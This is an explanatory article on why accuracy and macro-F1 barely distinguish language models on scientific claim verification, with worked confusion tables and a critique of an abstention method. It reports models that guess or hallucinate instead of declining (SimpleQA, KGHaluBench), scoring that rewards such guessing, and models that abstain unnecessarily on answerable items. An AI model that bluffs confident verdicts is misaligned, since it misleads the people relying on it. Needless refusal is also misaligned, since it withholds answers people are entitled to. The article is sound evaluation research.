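# Why accuracy and macro-F1 poorly separate language models on scientific verification

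## Scientific claim verification and the argument about its scores

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence, usually the abstract of a research paper, supports a scientific claim, refutes it or leaves it unresolved. Researchers first built specialised programs for the task and now often use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They usually rank these models by accuracy or a related score, macro-F1. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (February 2026), Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban argued that such scores barely distinguish one model from another and do not show whether a model can recognise when evidence is too weak to settle a claim.

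### The task

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task under the name "scientific claim verification". One of its examples is a claim from the COVID-19 pandemic that lopinavir/ritonavir, a pair of antiviral drugs, has produced favourable clinical responses as a treatment for coronavirus. One abstract supports the claim by reporting that the amount of virus fell significantly after treatment. The abstract doesn't include the fact that a falling viral load is a good clinical sign, so the reader has to know this already. Another abstract refutes the claim by reporting that the drugs failed to cure infected patients. An abstract that described only how the drugs bind to a viral enzyme, with no patients involved, would neither support nor refute the claim.

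The verdict describes how the abstract bears on the claim. Wadden and colleagues point out that determining whether the claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts. In *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues asked five language models and 23 college students separately whether a claim was true and whether the abstract supported it. In their set of 138 claims, a true claim may well be paired with an abstract that does not support it.

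The third answer is usually called "not enough information" (NEI), though some datasets use other names, such as "NoInfo". As with the other two answers, the scorer marks it right or wrong against the gold label, the answer that the test's annotators recorded as correct. This differs from abstaining, where the model gives no answer.

### SciFact and PubMedQA

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on two older datasets. Wadden and colleagues built one of them, SciFact, which holds 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly from biomedicine. To write each claim, annotators took a sentence in which one paper cites another and rewrote it as a claim about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. A different annotator then read the claim beside that abstract, chose a label, and marked the sentences that justified any "supports" or "refutes" label. Someone else independently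 labelled 232 of the claim–abstract pairs again. Agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Scientists seldom cite a paper for a claim it contradicts, so an expert in natural language processing created refuted claims by negating existing ones, mostly reversing the direction of an effect. For example, the expert changed a claim that a high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anaemia to one that it increases vulnerability to the condition. A model given the claims without the abstracts reached 44.5% accuracy, little better than always choosing the most common label, so the negations do not seem to be identifiable from their wording alone.

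Annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts, and the rest became the NEI items. An NEI label in SciFact therefore means that someone cited a paper for roughly this claim, but its abstract doesn't contain the evidence, which may still be in the body of the paper. These items are fairly hard because the abstract is nearly always on the right topic.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses biomedical papers whose titles are questions. The model reads the question and the abstract without its conclusion, then answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". One question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces the risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. According to the abstract, 16% of patients who took statins developed the condition, compared with 33% of those who did not (p = 0.005), and the gold label is "yes".

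Two medical students labelled 1,000 such questions. One could read the paper's conclusion, while the other had only the text a model is given. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they still disagreed on. The annotator without the conclusions scored 78.0% accuracy against the final labels on the test questions, and the annotator with them scored 90.4%. Jin and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds on human performance, because a group of annotators would do better than one. But each annotator also helped decide the final labels, which probably raised both scores.

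PubMedQA's "maybe" differs slightly from NEI. Jin and colleagues reserved it for papers in which the answer is yes under some conditions and no under others, or yes for one treatment and no for another. They label a trial "no" if it finds no significant difference between the treated and control groups. A small trial that could not have detected a real benefit would therefore be labelled "no", although many statisticians would call its evidence insufficient. Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless treat both "maybe" and NEI as answers meaning that the evidence is insufficient.

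| Dataset and split | Supports / yes | Refutes / no | NEI / maybe | Total | Public labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, training | 332 (41%) | 173 (21%) | 304 (38%) | 809 | yes |
| SciFact, development | 124 (41%) | 64 (21%) | 112 (37%) | 300 | yes |
| SciFact, test | 100 (33%) | 100 (33%) | 100 (33%) | 300 | no |
| PubMedQA, labelled questions | 552 (55%) | 338 (34%) | 110 (11%) | 1,000 | yes |

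The last column matters to anyone who wants to check a published score. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) provides labels only for the training and development claims in its *SciFact* repository. It withholds the test labels and scores submissions on a leaderboard, so researchers who compute scores themselves are nearly always working with the training or development claims.

The number of items can depend on which copy of the dataset a researcher uses. *Dataset Card for "scifact"*, on Hugging Face, where many researchers download their data, lists 450 rows for the 300 development claims. The extra rows may be there because a claim gets one row for each separate set of sentences that justifies its label. If so, the 112 NEI claims are more than a third of the claims but only a quarter of the rows, and the same model's accuracy can change depending on whether a researcher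 counts claims or rows.

A different mistake is easy to make with PubMedQA. All 1,000 labels are public, but only 500 of the questions form the official test set. According to the *PubMedQA* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made AI tests, the original release wrongly presented all 1,000 as test questions.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. F1 deals with one label at a time. Take the label "refutes". Let TP (true positives) be the number of refuted claims that the model labelled "refutes", FP (false positives) the number of other claims that it labelled "refutes", and FN (false negatives) the number of refuted claims to which it gave some other label. Then:

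- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- macro-F1 = the sum of the F1 scores of all labels / the number of labels

For the "refutes" label, precision is the share of the model's "refutes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of refuted claims that the model labels "refutes". F1 is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

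A program that always answers "yes" is a good check of the formulas. On PubMedQA its accuracy is 0.552, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Its precision on "yes" is also 0.552 and its recall is 1, so its F1 on that label is 2 × 0.552 / 1.552, or 0.711. Its F1 on "no" and "maybe" is zero. Macro-F1 is 0.711 / 3 = 0.237, and Jin and colleagues report the same figure, 23.71%.

A program that always gives the same answer and has accuracy *a* gets a macro-F1 of 2*a* / (1 + *a*) divided by the number of labels. The same formula applies when every gold label in the sample is identical and the model varies its answers, because precision on that label is then 1 and recall is *a*. In such a sample, macro-F1 depends only on accuracy, so reporting it adds no information.

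Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely on a normal mix of labels. The official PubMedQA leaderboard, whose latest entry dates from April 2024, lists a system built on GPT-3.5 with 79.6% accuracy, slightly above the human annotator's 78.0%. Its macro-F1 is 55.8%, against 72.2% for the human. A system that almost never got "maybe" right would show this pattern, because that label makes up 11% of the questions but a third of macro-F1. So macro-F1 sometimes reflects a weakness that accuracy does not, and an argument against accuracy does not necessarily apply to macro-F1.

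Wadden and colleagues designed an F1 for SciFact that pools all the abstracts that support or refute a claim, which differs from both accuracy and macro-F1. A model earns no direct credit for a correct NEI, so results on the SciFact leaderboard are not comparable with three-way accuracy.

### Separation

Abdaljalil and colleagues write of "limited separation" between models but do not define it. A workable definition compares the gap between two models with the gap that luck in the choice of test items could produce. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies of two models, their separation is

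(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / SE(*a*₁ − *a*₂),

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation. By convention, a value below about 2 is too small to rule out luck.

For one model with accuracy *a* on *n* items, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Inspect Evals lists an accuracy of 0.748 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on the 500 test questions of PubMedQA, with a standard error of 0.019, as the formula gives. If two such models made their errors independently, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.019, or about 0.027, and a gap of more than five percentage points would be needed to separate them at the 95% confidence level. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a smaller gap can be enough.

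The top three systems on the PubMedQA leaderboard score 82.0%, 81.8% and 81.6%. The test has 500 questions, so each system answered only one more correctly than the next, too few to separate them. The scores easily separate all three from the last-place system, which scores 55.8%. SciFact's test set is smaller, with 300 claims. Wadden and colleagues estimated how much scores on it vary by chance by drawing 10,000 new test sets from those claims, with replacement. When their system received the right abstracts, its F1 was 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

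We can't tell from the scores alone whether a small gap means that two models are about equally good or that the test is too small or too noisy to show the difference.

### The argument

Abdaljalil and colleagues' argument can be broken into four premises. A "forced-answer score" here means accuracy or macro-F1 over every item, with no option to abstain.

1. Forced-answer scores differ little between models on these tasks.
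2. Models with similar scores differ in how reliably they judge whether the evidence suffices.
3. A false verdict in science costs more than a withheld one.
4. Larger models are not reliably more correct.

They conclude from these premises that accuracy alone is "a weak indicator of reliability". The following sections test each premise separately, since one could be false even if the others are true.

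The paper relies on its own experiment as evidence that scores differ little. The six models' accuracies on SciFact all lie between 0.395 and 0.405, but on PubMedQA they range from 0.35 to 0.56. Scores also varied widely when Curtis and colleagues asked their five models to label claims without any worked examples. F1 on "supports" ranged from 0.59 to 0.87, though on fewer than 140 claims.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that models with similar scores differ in reliability. If models with equal accuracy were also equally good at spotting insufficient evidence, a narrow band of scores would simply mean that the models were equals, and accuracy would be an adequate measure. The paper's support for the premise is mixed. It claims that its alternative measures distinguish models with similar accuracy, but it also reports that the differences between models narrow substantially once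 all of them answer the same share of the items.

The paper assumes that losses follow the order ℓ_fs > ℓ_fr > ℓ_⊥ = 0: affirming an unsupported claim carries the largest loss, rejecting a supported one carries a smaller loss, and abstaining carries none. The motivating example is endorsing a treatment that does not work. Taken literally, zero loss for abstaining would make a system that never answers the best one. Abdaljalil and colleagues avoid this by asking for the lowest error rate at a given coverage, the share of items that the system answers. Their argument requires only that abstaining carry a smaller loss than being wrong, which is easier to accept for a treatment decision than for, say, a first sift through the literature.

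Someone who cannot choose a model by its accuracy might just take the largest one available. The fourth premise, about model size, is meant to rule out that choice. The argument against accuracy would still hold without this premise.

Accuracy can hide differences in reliability. One hypothetical pair of models with equal accuracy and different errors is enough to prove this, without an experiment. That these six models actually show such differences on these two datasets is a separate claim, which depends on the data and could be wrong even though the general point holds.

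## How equal accuracy can hide different errors

Suppose two models label the same 100 claims. The gold label is "supported" for 40 of them, "refuted" for 30 and NEI for 30. One model is cautious and often answers NEI, while the other is bold and rarely does.

| Gold label | Cautious: supported | Cautious: refuted | Cautious: NEI | Bold: supported | Bold: refuted | Bold: NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
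| Supported (40) | 22 | 1 | 17 | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Refuted (30) | 1 | 12 | 17 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| NEI (30) | 2 | 2 | 26 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| All claims (100) | 25 | 15 | 60 | 51 | 34 | 15 |

The cautious model gets 22 + 12 + 26 = 60 claims right, and the bold model gets 32 + 20 + 8 = 60 right. Both are 60% accurate and make 40 errors.

The cautious model gives 40 decided verdicts (answers of "supported" or "refuted"), and 6 of them are wrong. The bold model gives 85, and 33 are wrong. Someone who acted on every decided verdict would be wrong 15% of the time with the cautious model and 39% with the bold one.

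The cautious model's other 34 errors are unnecessary NEIs, in which the model answers that the abstract does not settle the claim when it does. The bold model makes 7 such errors. It gives the correct verdict on 52 of the 70 claims that the evidence settles, compared with 34 for the cautious model, so a reader who wants as many answers as possible might still prefer the bold model.

These figures don't prove that the cautious model is better at judging evidence. It may just require more evidence before giving a definite verdict, and a different instruction might make the bold model do the same. To compare their skill, a researcher would have to rank each model's answers by confidence and compare error rates at equal coverage.

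### The cost of an error

Accuracy weights a false verdict and an unnecessary NEI equally. Suppose a false verdict is *c* times as harmful as an unnecessary NEI. The weighted error totals are then 6*c* + 34 for the cautious model and 33*c* + 7 for the bold one, which are equal only if *c* = 1. If a false verdict is five times as harmful, as it might be for a doctor choosing a treatment, the totals are 64 and 172. If it is half as harmful, as it might be for someone collecting papers to read later, the totals are 37 and 23.5, and the bold model is the better choice.

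The same reasoning works for any two models with equal accuracy. If a model makes *E* errors and *F* of them are false verdicts, its cost is

*cF* + (*E* − *F*) = *E* + (*c* − 1)*F*.

Models with equal accuracy on the same test have equal *E*. Whenever *c* is above 1, the one with fewer false verdicts is better, but accuracy does not measure *F*. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume unequal costs when they design their system but calculate its error rates with a "0–1 loss", which counts every wrong label as one error.

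Two models' accuracy can also be equal only because of the proportions of supported, refuted and NEI claims in the dataset. The cautious model is right on 55% of the supported claims, 40% of the refuted ones and 87% of the NEI ones, and the bold model on 80%, 67% and 27%. If these rates held on other datasets, the cautious model would lead by 64% to 57% on SciFact's development claims, 37% of which are NEI. It would trail by 53% to 70% on PubMedQA's labelled questions, where "maybe" makes up only 11%.

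### What macro-F1 adds

The cautious model labels 25 claims "supported" and is correct on 22 of them. The gold label is "supported" for 40 claims, so the model's F1 on that class is 2 × 22 / (25 + 40) = 0.677.

| Model | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, NEI | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.677 | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.596 |
| Bold | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.561 |

The bold model does better on "supported" and "refuted", but its low F1 on NEI outweighs this, so the cautious model has a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.596 versus 0.561). These scores don't show that one model gives more than five times as many false verdicts as the other.

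Macro-F1 changes how much each label counts, but it doesn't account for how much harm an error does. The bold model labels four refuted claims NEI. If it had labeled them "supported" instead, its accuracy would stay at 60%, because those four answers were already wrong, and its macro-F1 would rise from 0.561 to 0.563. Yet for most purposes the model would be worse, since it would endorse four more claims that the evidence contradicts.

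This happens because the four errors lower F1 on "supported" instead of F1 on NEI. F1 on NEI rises from 16/45 to 16/41, a gain of 0.035, while F1 on "supported" falls from 64/91 to 64/95, a loss of 0.030. The bold model seldom answers NEI and very often answers "supported", so four errors change F1 more on NEI.

### When only one label occurs

The earlier formula for a program that always gives the same answer comes from counting its errors. If a model has accuracy *a* on a test of *n* items, it gets *na* items right and *n*(1 − *a*) wrong.

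Suppose first that every gold label is "supported". The model's correct answers are all true positives for that label, and its errors are all false negatives. There are no false positives, because there are no other claims that it could wrongly call "supported". Therefore

F1 = 2*an* / (2*an* + (1 − *a*)*n*) = 2*a* / (1 + *a*).

Now suppose the gold labels vary but the model always answers "supported". All its errors are then false positives. F1 depends on false positives and false negatives only through their sum, so it is again 2*a* / (1 + *a*).

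In both cases the other two labels have no true positives, and their F1 is zero. The average over three labels is

macro-F1 = (1/3) × 2*a* / (1 + *a*).

Here, macro-F1 rises steadily with accuracy *a*, so the two metrics rank models in exactly the same order. Macro-F1 also shrinks the differences between models. Around 40% accuracy, one more percentage point of accuracy adds only about a third of a point to macro-F1, and even a perfect model scores 0.333.

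The factor of one third depends on the convention for scoring a label that occurs neither among the gold labels nor among the answers, since its F1 is 0/0. Counting it as zero keeps the factor. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026), a comparison of models on Arabic-language tasks, instead averages only over labels that occur among the gold labels or the answers. Under that rule, a model that answers "supported" to 100 supported claims has a macro-F1 of 1.

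All six SciFact results from Abdaljalil and colleagues lie within 0.001 of the curve for three labels. For example, an accuracy of 0.395 goes with a macro-F1 of 0.189, and 0.405 goes with 0.192. The macro-F1 scores on SciFact therefore add no evidence beyond accuracy that the models are hard to tell apart.

### Similar accuracy in real models

Three studies have found similar accuracy but very different reliability, either between models or between models and people. None of them tested verification, in which a model receives evidence and judges whether it settles a claim. Two tested how well models recall facts, and one tested how well they predict results.

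SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, each with a single correct answer, that models answer from memory. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on it. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answered 24%. But o4-mini declined almost no questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it declined, getting about one in 26 of them right would have matched o4-mini's accuracy. OpenAI uses the comparison to argue that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing.

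*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 25 models ten sets of 150 questions. Each question named a random subject from the public database Wikidata and asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter picked out the responses that declined to answer. It then compared the rest with a description of the subject and counted those that did not resemble it as hallucinations.

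Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, matched the description equally often, in 38.80% of their responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%.

| Test | Model | Correct or matching | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| KGHaluBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% | 44% |
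| KGHaluBench | Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% | 60% |

With 1,500 responses from each model, the gap in hallucinations is about 16 times its standard error, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain it. The exact rates are less certain, because the filter agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

The 38.80% figure does not measure accuracy, because a response can describe the right person and still get all three facts wrong. Robertson and colleagues publish an accuracy score, adjusted for question difficulty, on which Llama leads Gemma by 28.89% to 19.54%. But the score gives one point for declining to answer and three for getting every fact right. Their other figures allow this credit for declining to be removed, and the two models are then about equally accurate. Both got roughly half of the facts wrong in the responses that matched the description, which leaves about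 18.4% of all the requested facts correct for Llama and 18.8% for Gemma.

Robertson and colleagues also observe that models with similar matching rates hallucinated less if they declined more often. This has to be true, because the shares of matching, declined and hallucinated answers add up to 100%. But the experiment does show how much two equally accurate models can differ in how often they decline and hallucinate.

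Scores that give credit for declining to answer can hide differences too. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini have similar adjusted accuracy on KGHaluBench, at 48.13% and 49.58%. But GPT-4.1-mini answered nearly every question, while GPT-5-mini declined half. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1-mini got about 49% of the requested facts right and GPT-5-mini about 33%.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of reliability, whether models can tell which of their own answers are right. They asked 15 models and a group of human experts to predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The 405 questions came from papers published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. One question was how two kinds of capuchin monkey would compare in tests of social tolerance and problem-solving.

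The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. In an earlier version of the paper by Sehwag and colleagues, the experts scored 20.2%, GPT-5.2 20.6% and o3-mini 19.8%. These similar averages hide differences between subjects. The experts scored 26.0% in physics but only 8.8% in chemistry, while GPT-5.2 scored 22.0% and 19.0%.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their ratings of their own confidence were no more informative. A scientist could therefore use the experts' ratings to decide which of their predictions to trust, but could not do the same with the models' ratings.

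If experts were right on 20% of all questions and 80% of those they rated most feasible, the most feasible group made up at most a quarter of the questions. The models also scored higher on the questions that experts considered feasible, so some questions were easier for them, but they failed to identify these in their own ratings. Sehwag and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier and relied on the models' self-reports. Newer models, or other measures of confidence, might do better.

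### Tests that already include NEI

SciFact doesn't force a model to guess, because NEI is a permitted answer and earns full credit when the abstract lacks the evidence. Abdaljalil and colleagues criticize evaluations in which a model "must always produce a definitive answer", but this describes SciFact and PubMedQA poorly. SimpleQA is importantly different because every question in it has an answer and declining is never correct.

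The objection is only partly right, because an NEI is wrong whenever the abstract does settle the claim. A model that is unsure whether the evidence suffices therefore risks an error whichever answer it gives. Suppose it gives a claim a 45% chance of being supported, 15% of being refuted and 40% of being NEI. "Supported" is most likely to be right, so it is the best answer for accuracy, even though it has a 55% chance of being a false verdict. With the costs used earlier, the expected cost is 0.55*c* for "supported" and 0.60 for NEI, so NEI is the better answer once a false verdict costs about 10% more than an unnecessary NEI.

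Abdaljalil and colleagues distinguish NEI from abstention. Their system can answer NEI and then withhold that answer if its confidence is low. An NEI that it does not withhold counts as an error if the abstract supports or refutes the claim. Their error rate is therefore not comparable with the 15% and 39% in the example, which cover only decided verdicts.

Another objection is that a new kind of score is unnecessary, because recall for each label already shows the difference. In the example, recall on NEI is 87% for the cautious model and 27% for the bold one. This objection is largely correct, and studies of claim verification have found such differences by looking at individual labels. *Veri-R1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to verify claims, reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had notably poor recall on NEI because it labelled many of those claims "refuted".

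Fact-checking systems can also overuse different labels on different datasets. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), they answer "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC, a dataset that also has a label for conflicting evidence. On ClimateCheck, which compares social-media claims with scientific articles, they often answer NEI when a post states a scientific finding informally. An accuracy score for each dataset would not reveal either pattern.

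Accuracy can mislead even when it measures only whether a model notices missing information. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested this by treating NEI as a yes-or-no question. Accuracy was high, but precision, recall and F1 were low. Most claims came with enough information, so the models could achieve high accuracy by giving a verdict on about 90% of them, even though they often failed to answer NEI when they should have.

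Recall on NEI is not enough by itself, since a program that always answers NEI has perfect recall on that label. Readers also need precision to know how far to trust a particular verdict. When the cautious model answers "supported", it is right 22 times out of 25 (88%), while the bold model is right 32 times out of 51 (63%). Readers can calculate both recall and precision from a table of answers by gold label, like the one for the 100 claims, which has nine numbers per model. The results tables of Abdaljalil and colleagues give accuracy, macro-F1 and three measures based on confidence, but no figures for individual labels.

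However, even the full table can't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, which is a difference Sehwag and colleagues found between experts and models. Two models could agree on all 100 claims, and so have identical tables, even if only one was less confident in its wrong answers.

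## When evidence suffices, and when it is missing, partial or conflicting

A test can mark an NEI answer right or wrong only if its makers have decided how much evidence is enough. Evidence is sufficient for a claim, under a given standard of proof, if a reader applying that standard can conclude from the evidence that the claim is supported or refuted. Whether an abstract is sufficient therefore depends on the standard. One small trial may be enough for a researcher choosing what to study next, but not for an agency deciding whether to approve a drug.

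*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for question answering in general. A passage is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and a passage that contains a wrong answer can still be sufficient. Readers may combine facts from the passage but may not add missing links. For example, a passage that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

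SciFact's annotators were more lenient, because they let readers use background knowledge, as in the example of the falling viral load. Joren and colleagues count a passage as insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge from outside it, so the abstract in that example would probably be insufficient by their rule.

### Four ways evidence can fall short

Evidence is missing if none of it addresses the outcome in the claim. For example, the claim might be that closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. A trial that compared the two treatments but didn't count strokes would leave that question open.

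Partial evidence covers only some of the claim. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, use a claim about olaparib, a cancer drug, as maintenance treatment for women whose ovarian cancer has responded to first-line chemotherapy. One passage reports that olaparib delayed the disease in women who had relapsed, so it matches the claim's drug and result but not its patients. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, give the example of a PubMedQA question about whether rugby headgear prevents concussion. The abstract's figures measure only how many people thought that it could, which was 62% of players and 33% of coaches.

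Evidence conflicts if one part supports the claim and another part contradicts it. In another case that Krishna and colleagues built, older adults who took vitamin D with calcium had fewer falls, while those given a large annual dose of vitamin D in a trial had more.

A claim can also be too ambiguous for any evidence to settle. In the claim that early treatment helps people with HIV, "early" might mean soon after infection or before the immune system has weakened. A trial that enrolled people with healthy immune systems, regardless of when they were infected, would test only the second meaning.

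These categories overlap. The vitamin D trials conflict if the claim is about vitamin D in general, but the disagreement may disappear if the claim specifies a dose. Joren and colleagues consider evidence sufficient for an ambiguous question if it separates the possible meanings and answers each one, so they might count the two trials together as sufficient.

Each of these problems has a different remedy. A reader can look for another study if evidence is missing, compare the quality of the trials if they conflict, or ask what the claim means if it is ambiguous. A single NEI label covers all of these, so even a model's recall on NEI doesn't show which problems the model can recognise.

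### Evidence, self-doubt and lucky guesses

A system answers NEI when it judges that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, and abstains when it doubts its own answer. A competent reader of an abstract about how lopinavir binds to a viral enzyme can be almost certain that it doesn't settle whether the drug helps patients, and should confidently answer NEI rather than abstain. Conversely, an abstract may settle a claim through a statistical analysis that the system can't follow reliably. Abstaining is then sensible even though the evidence suffices.

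A model can also give a correct verdict from memory or by luck. Wen and colleagues removed the abstracts from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions written by biomedical experts, such as whether the hormone apelin usually decreases in diabetes. GPT-3.5 still answered many of the questions, and about 90% of the answers in a small sample were correct. But when the researchers replaced words such as "decreased" with their opposites in some of the questions, GPT-3.5 still answered "yes" every time, so at least some of its correct answers were luck.

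In scientific verification, the gold label is NEI (not enough information) if the abstract lacks the evidence, so a model that answers "supported" because it guesses or remembers that the claim is true makes an error. Ordinary question answering gives full credit for a correct guess.

Studies often confuse a model's doubt about its own answer with its judgement of the evidence. Wen and colleagues told models to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure, but counted that reply as correct on PubMedQA if the gold label was "maybe", which describes the evidence. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026), a study of claims about short videos, uses "abstention" for an answer of "insufficient", which it scores as one of three labels. With this option, the system recognised nearly twice as many of the insufficient cases as the same search without it.

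By contrast, *Rethinking LLM Verification*, by Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, studied multiple-choice medical questions that all have an answer, so abstention reflected a model's difficulty with a question rather than a gap in the evidence. Models abstained when their confidence was lower, and the researchers used abstention as a signal to consult a structured medical vocabulary. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 92.5%.

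Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 search tools and asked it to check 95 claims, of which 57 were true and 38 false. The model could answer "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", and chose "uncertain" six times. The gold labels are only "true" and "false", so "uncertain" always lowers accuracy, and the results can't show whether the evidence for those six claims was too weak.

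On the other 89 claims, the system made two errors (97.8% accuracy). The same model with web search and no option to abstain also made two errors, but on all 95 claims (97.9%). Abstaining therefore didn't produce fewer wrong verdicts than the simpler method. Yang notes that five of the six uncertain claims rested on web pages, news or forums rather than academic papers, but so did most of the claims in the test.

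### Why one confidence score can fail

Abdaljalil and colleagues calculate confidence from the evidence. A language model splits the claim into conditions and marks some of them as critical. A separate program then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence entails the condition, meaning that the condition follows from it, and the probability that the sentence contradicts it. For each condition, the system keeps the highest probability of each kind, *s*_ent and *s*_con, which may come from different sentences. The confidence score is

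conf = the largest value of |*s*_ent − *s*_con| among the critical conditions.

A condition counts as contradicted if *s*_con reaches the contradiction threshold, as supported if *s*_con is below that threshold and *s*_ent reaches its own, and as missing otherwise. On SciFact, a claim is labelled "refutes" if at least one critical condition is contradicted, "supports" if every critical condition is supported, and NEI otherwise. The table applies these rules to invented probabilities, with both thresholds at 0.7.

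| Evidence | *s*_ent | *s*_con | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.91 | supports |
| Nothing relevant | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | NEI |
| Strong evidence on both sides | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | refutes |
| Two conditions, one supported and one missing | 0.93 and 0.03 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.91 | NEI |

Confidence is 0.01 both when there is no evidence and when there is strong evidence on both sides, so any cut-off that withholds an answer in one case also withholds it in the other. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their score can't distinguish these cases, and suggest measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately in future work.

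They consider low confidence appropriate in both cases. That is reasonable for the conflicting evidence, since "refutes" is a doubtful answer there. But if the abstract contains nothing relevant, NEI is correct, and the system would withhold that correct answer before almost any other.

If a claim has only one critical condition, the system can never be highly confident in an NEI answer. It answers NEI only if both probabilities are below 0.7, so they must differ by less than 0.7. The same limit applies to every "maybe" on PubMedQA, because the system gives that answer only if it finds no critical condition supported or contradicted.

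When a claim has several conditions, an NEI verdict can have high confidence for the wrong reason. Suppose the system splits the olaparib claim into one condition about the drug's effect and another about first-line treatment, and finds evidence only for the effect. As the last row shows, the NEI verdict's confidence of 0.91 comes from the supported condition, not from any sign that evidence for the other is missing. On PubMedQA, one supported critical condition is enough for "yes" if none is contradicted, so the same probabilities would produce a confident "yes" from partial evidence.

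Joren and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict errors from a language model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct and a separate program's judgement of whether the passage was sufficient. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, using both signals rather than the language model's estimate alone raised the accuracy of the answers Gemma 2 27B gave by more than 10% at some levels of coverage. On Musique, a harder set of questions on which Gemma got few answers right, the sufficiency judgement added nothing.

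### Experiments that change the evidence

Changing the evidence while keeping the question the same tests more directly whether a model can detect insufficient evidence. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 with six models that are now old. For PubMedQA questions, they supplied the right abstract, no abstract or an abstract from an unrelated question. The table shows how often each model answered "Unanswerable".

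| Model | Right abstract, gold "maybe" | Right abstract, gold "yes" or "no" | No abstract, gold "yes" or "no" | Unrelated abstract, gold "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 34.5% | 37.3% | 30.3% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 60.0% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 24.5% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8% | 20.4% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
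| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 30.1% | 91.7% | 100.0% |

Given the right abstract, the models often declined to answer, but most did so about as often on questions with a definite answer as on the "maybe" questions, which the annotators considered uncertain. GPT-4o shows the largest difference, at 8 points, but this is only about 1.2 times its standard error because the test has about 55 "maybe" questions.

Most models detected when the abstract was unrelated. Flan-T5 never declined to answer when given no abstract, but declined 91.5% of the time when given an irrelevant one. The type of question also mattered. On BioASQ, no model ever declined when given an unrelated abstract, and the models tended to answer "no" instead.

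GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both had 61.2% accuracy on PubMedQA when given the right abstracts. We can use the rates in the table to work out roughly what kinds of errors they made.

| Model | Correct | Wrong "yes" or "no" | Unnecessary "Unanswerable" | Wrong, as a share of "yes" and "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 306 | 103 | 91 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 306 | 60 | 134 | 17% |

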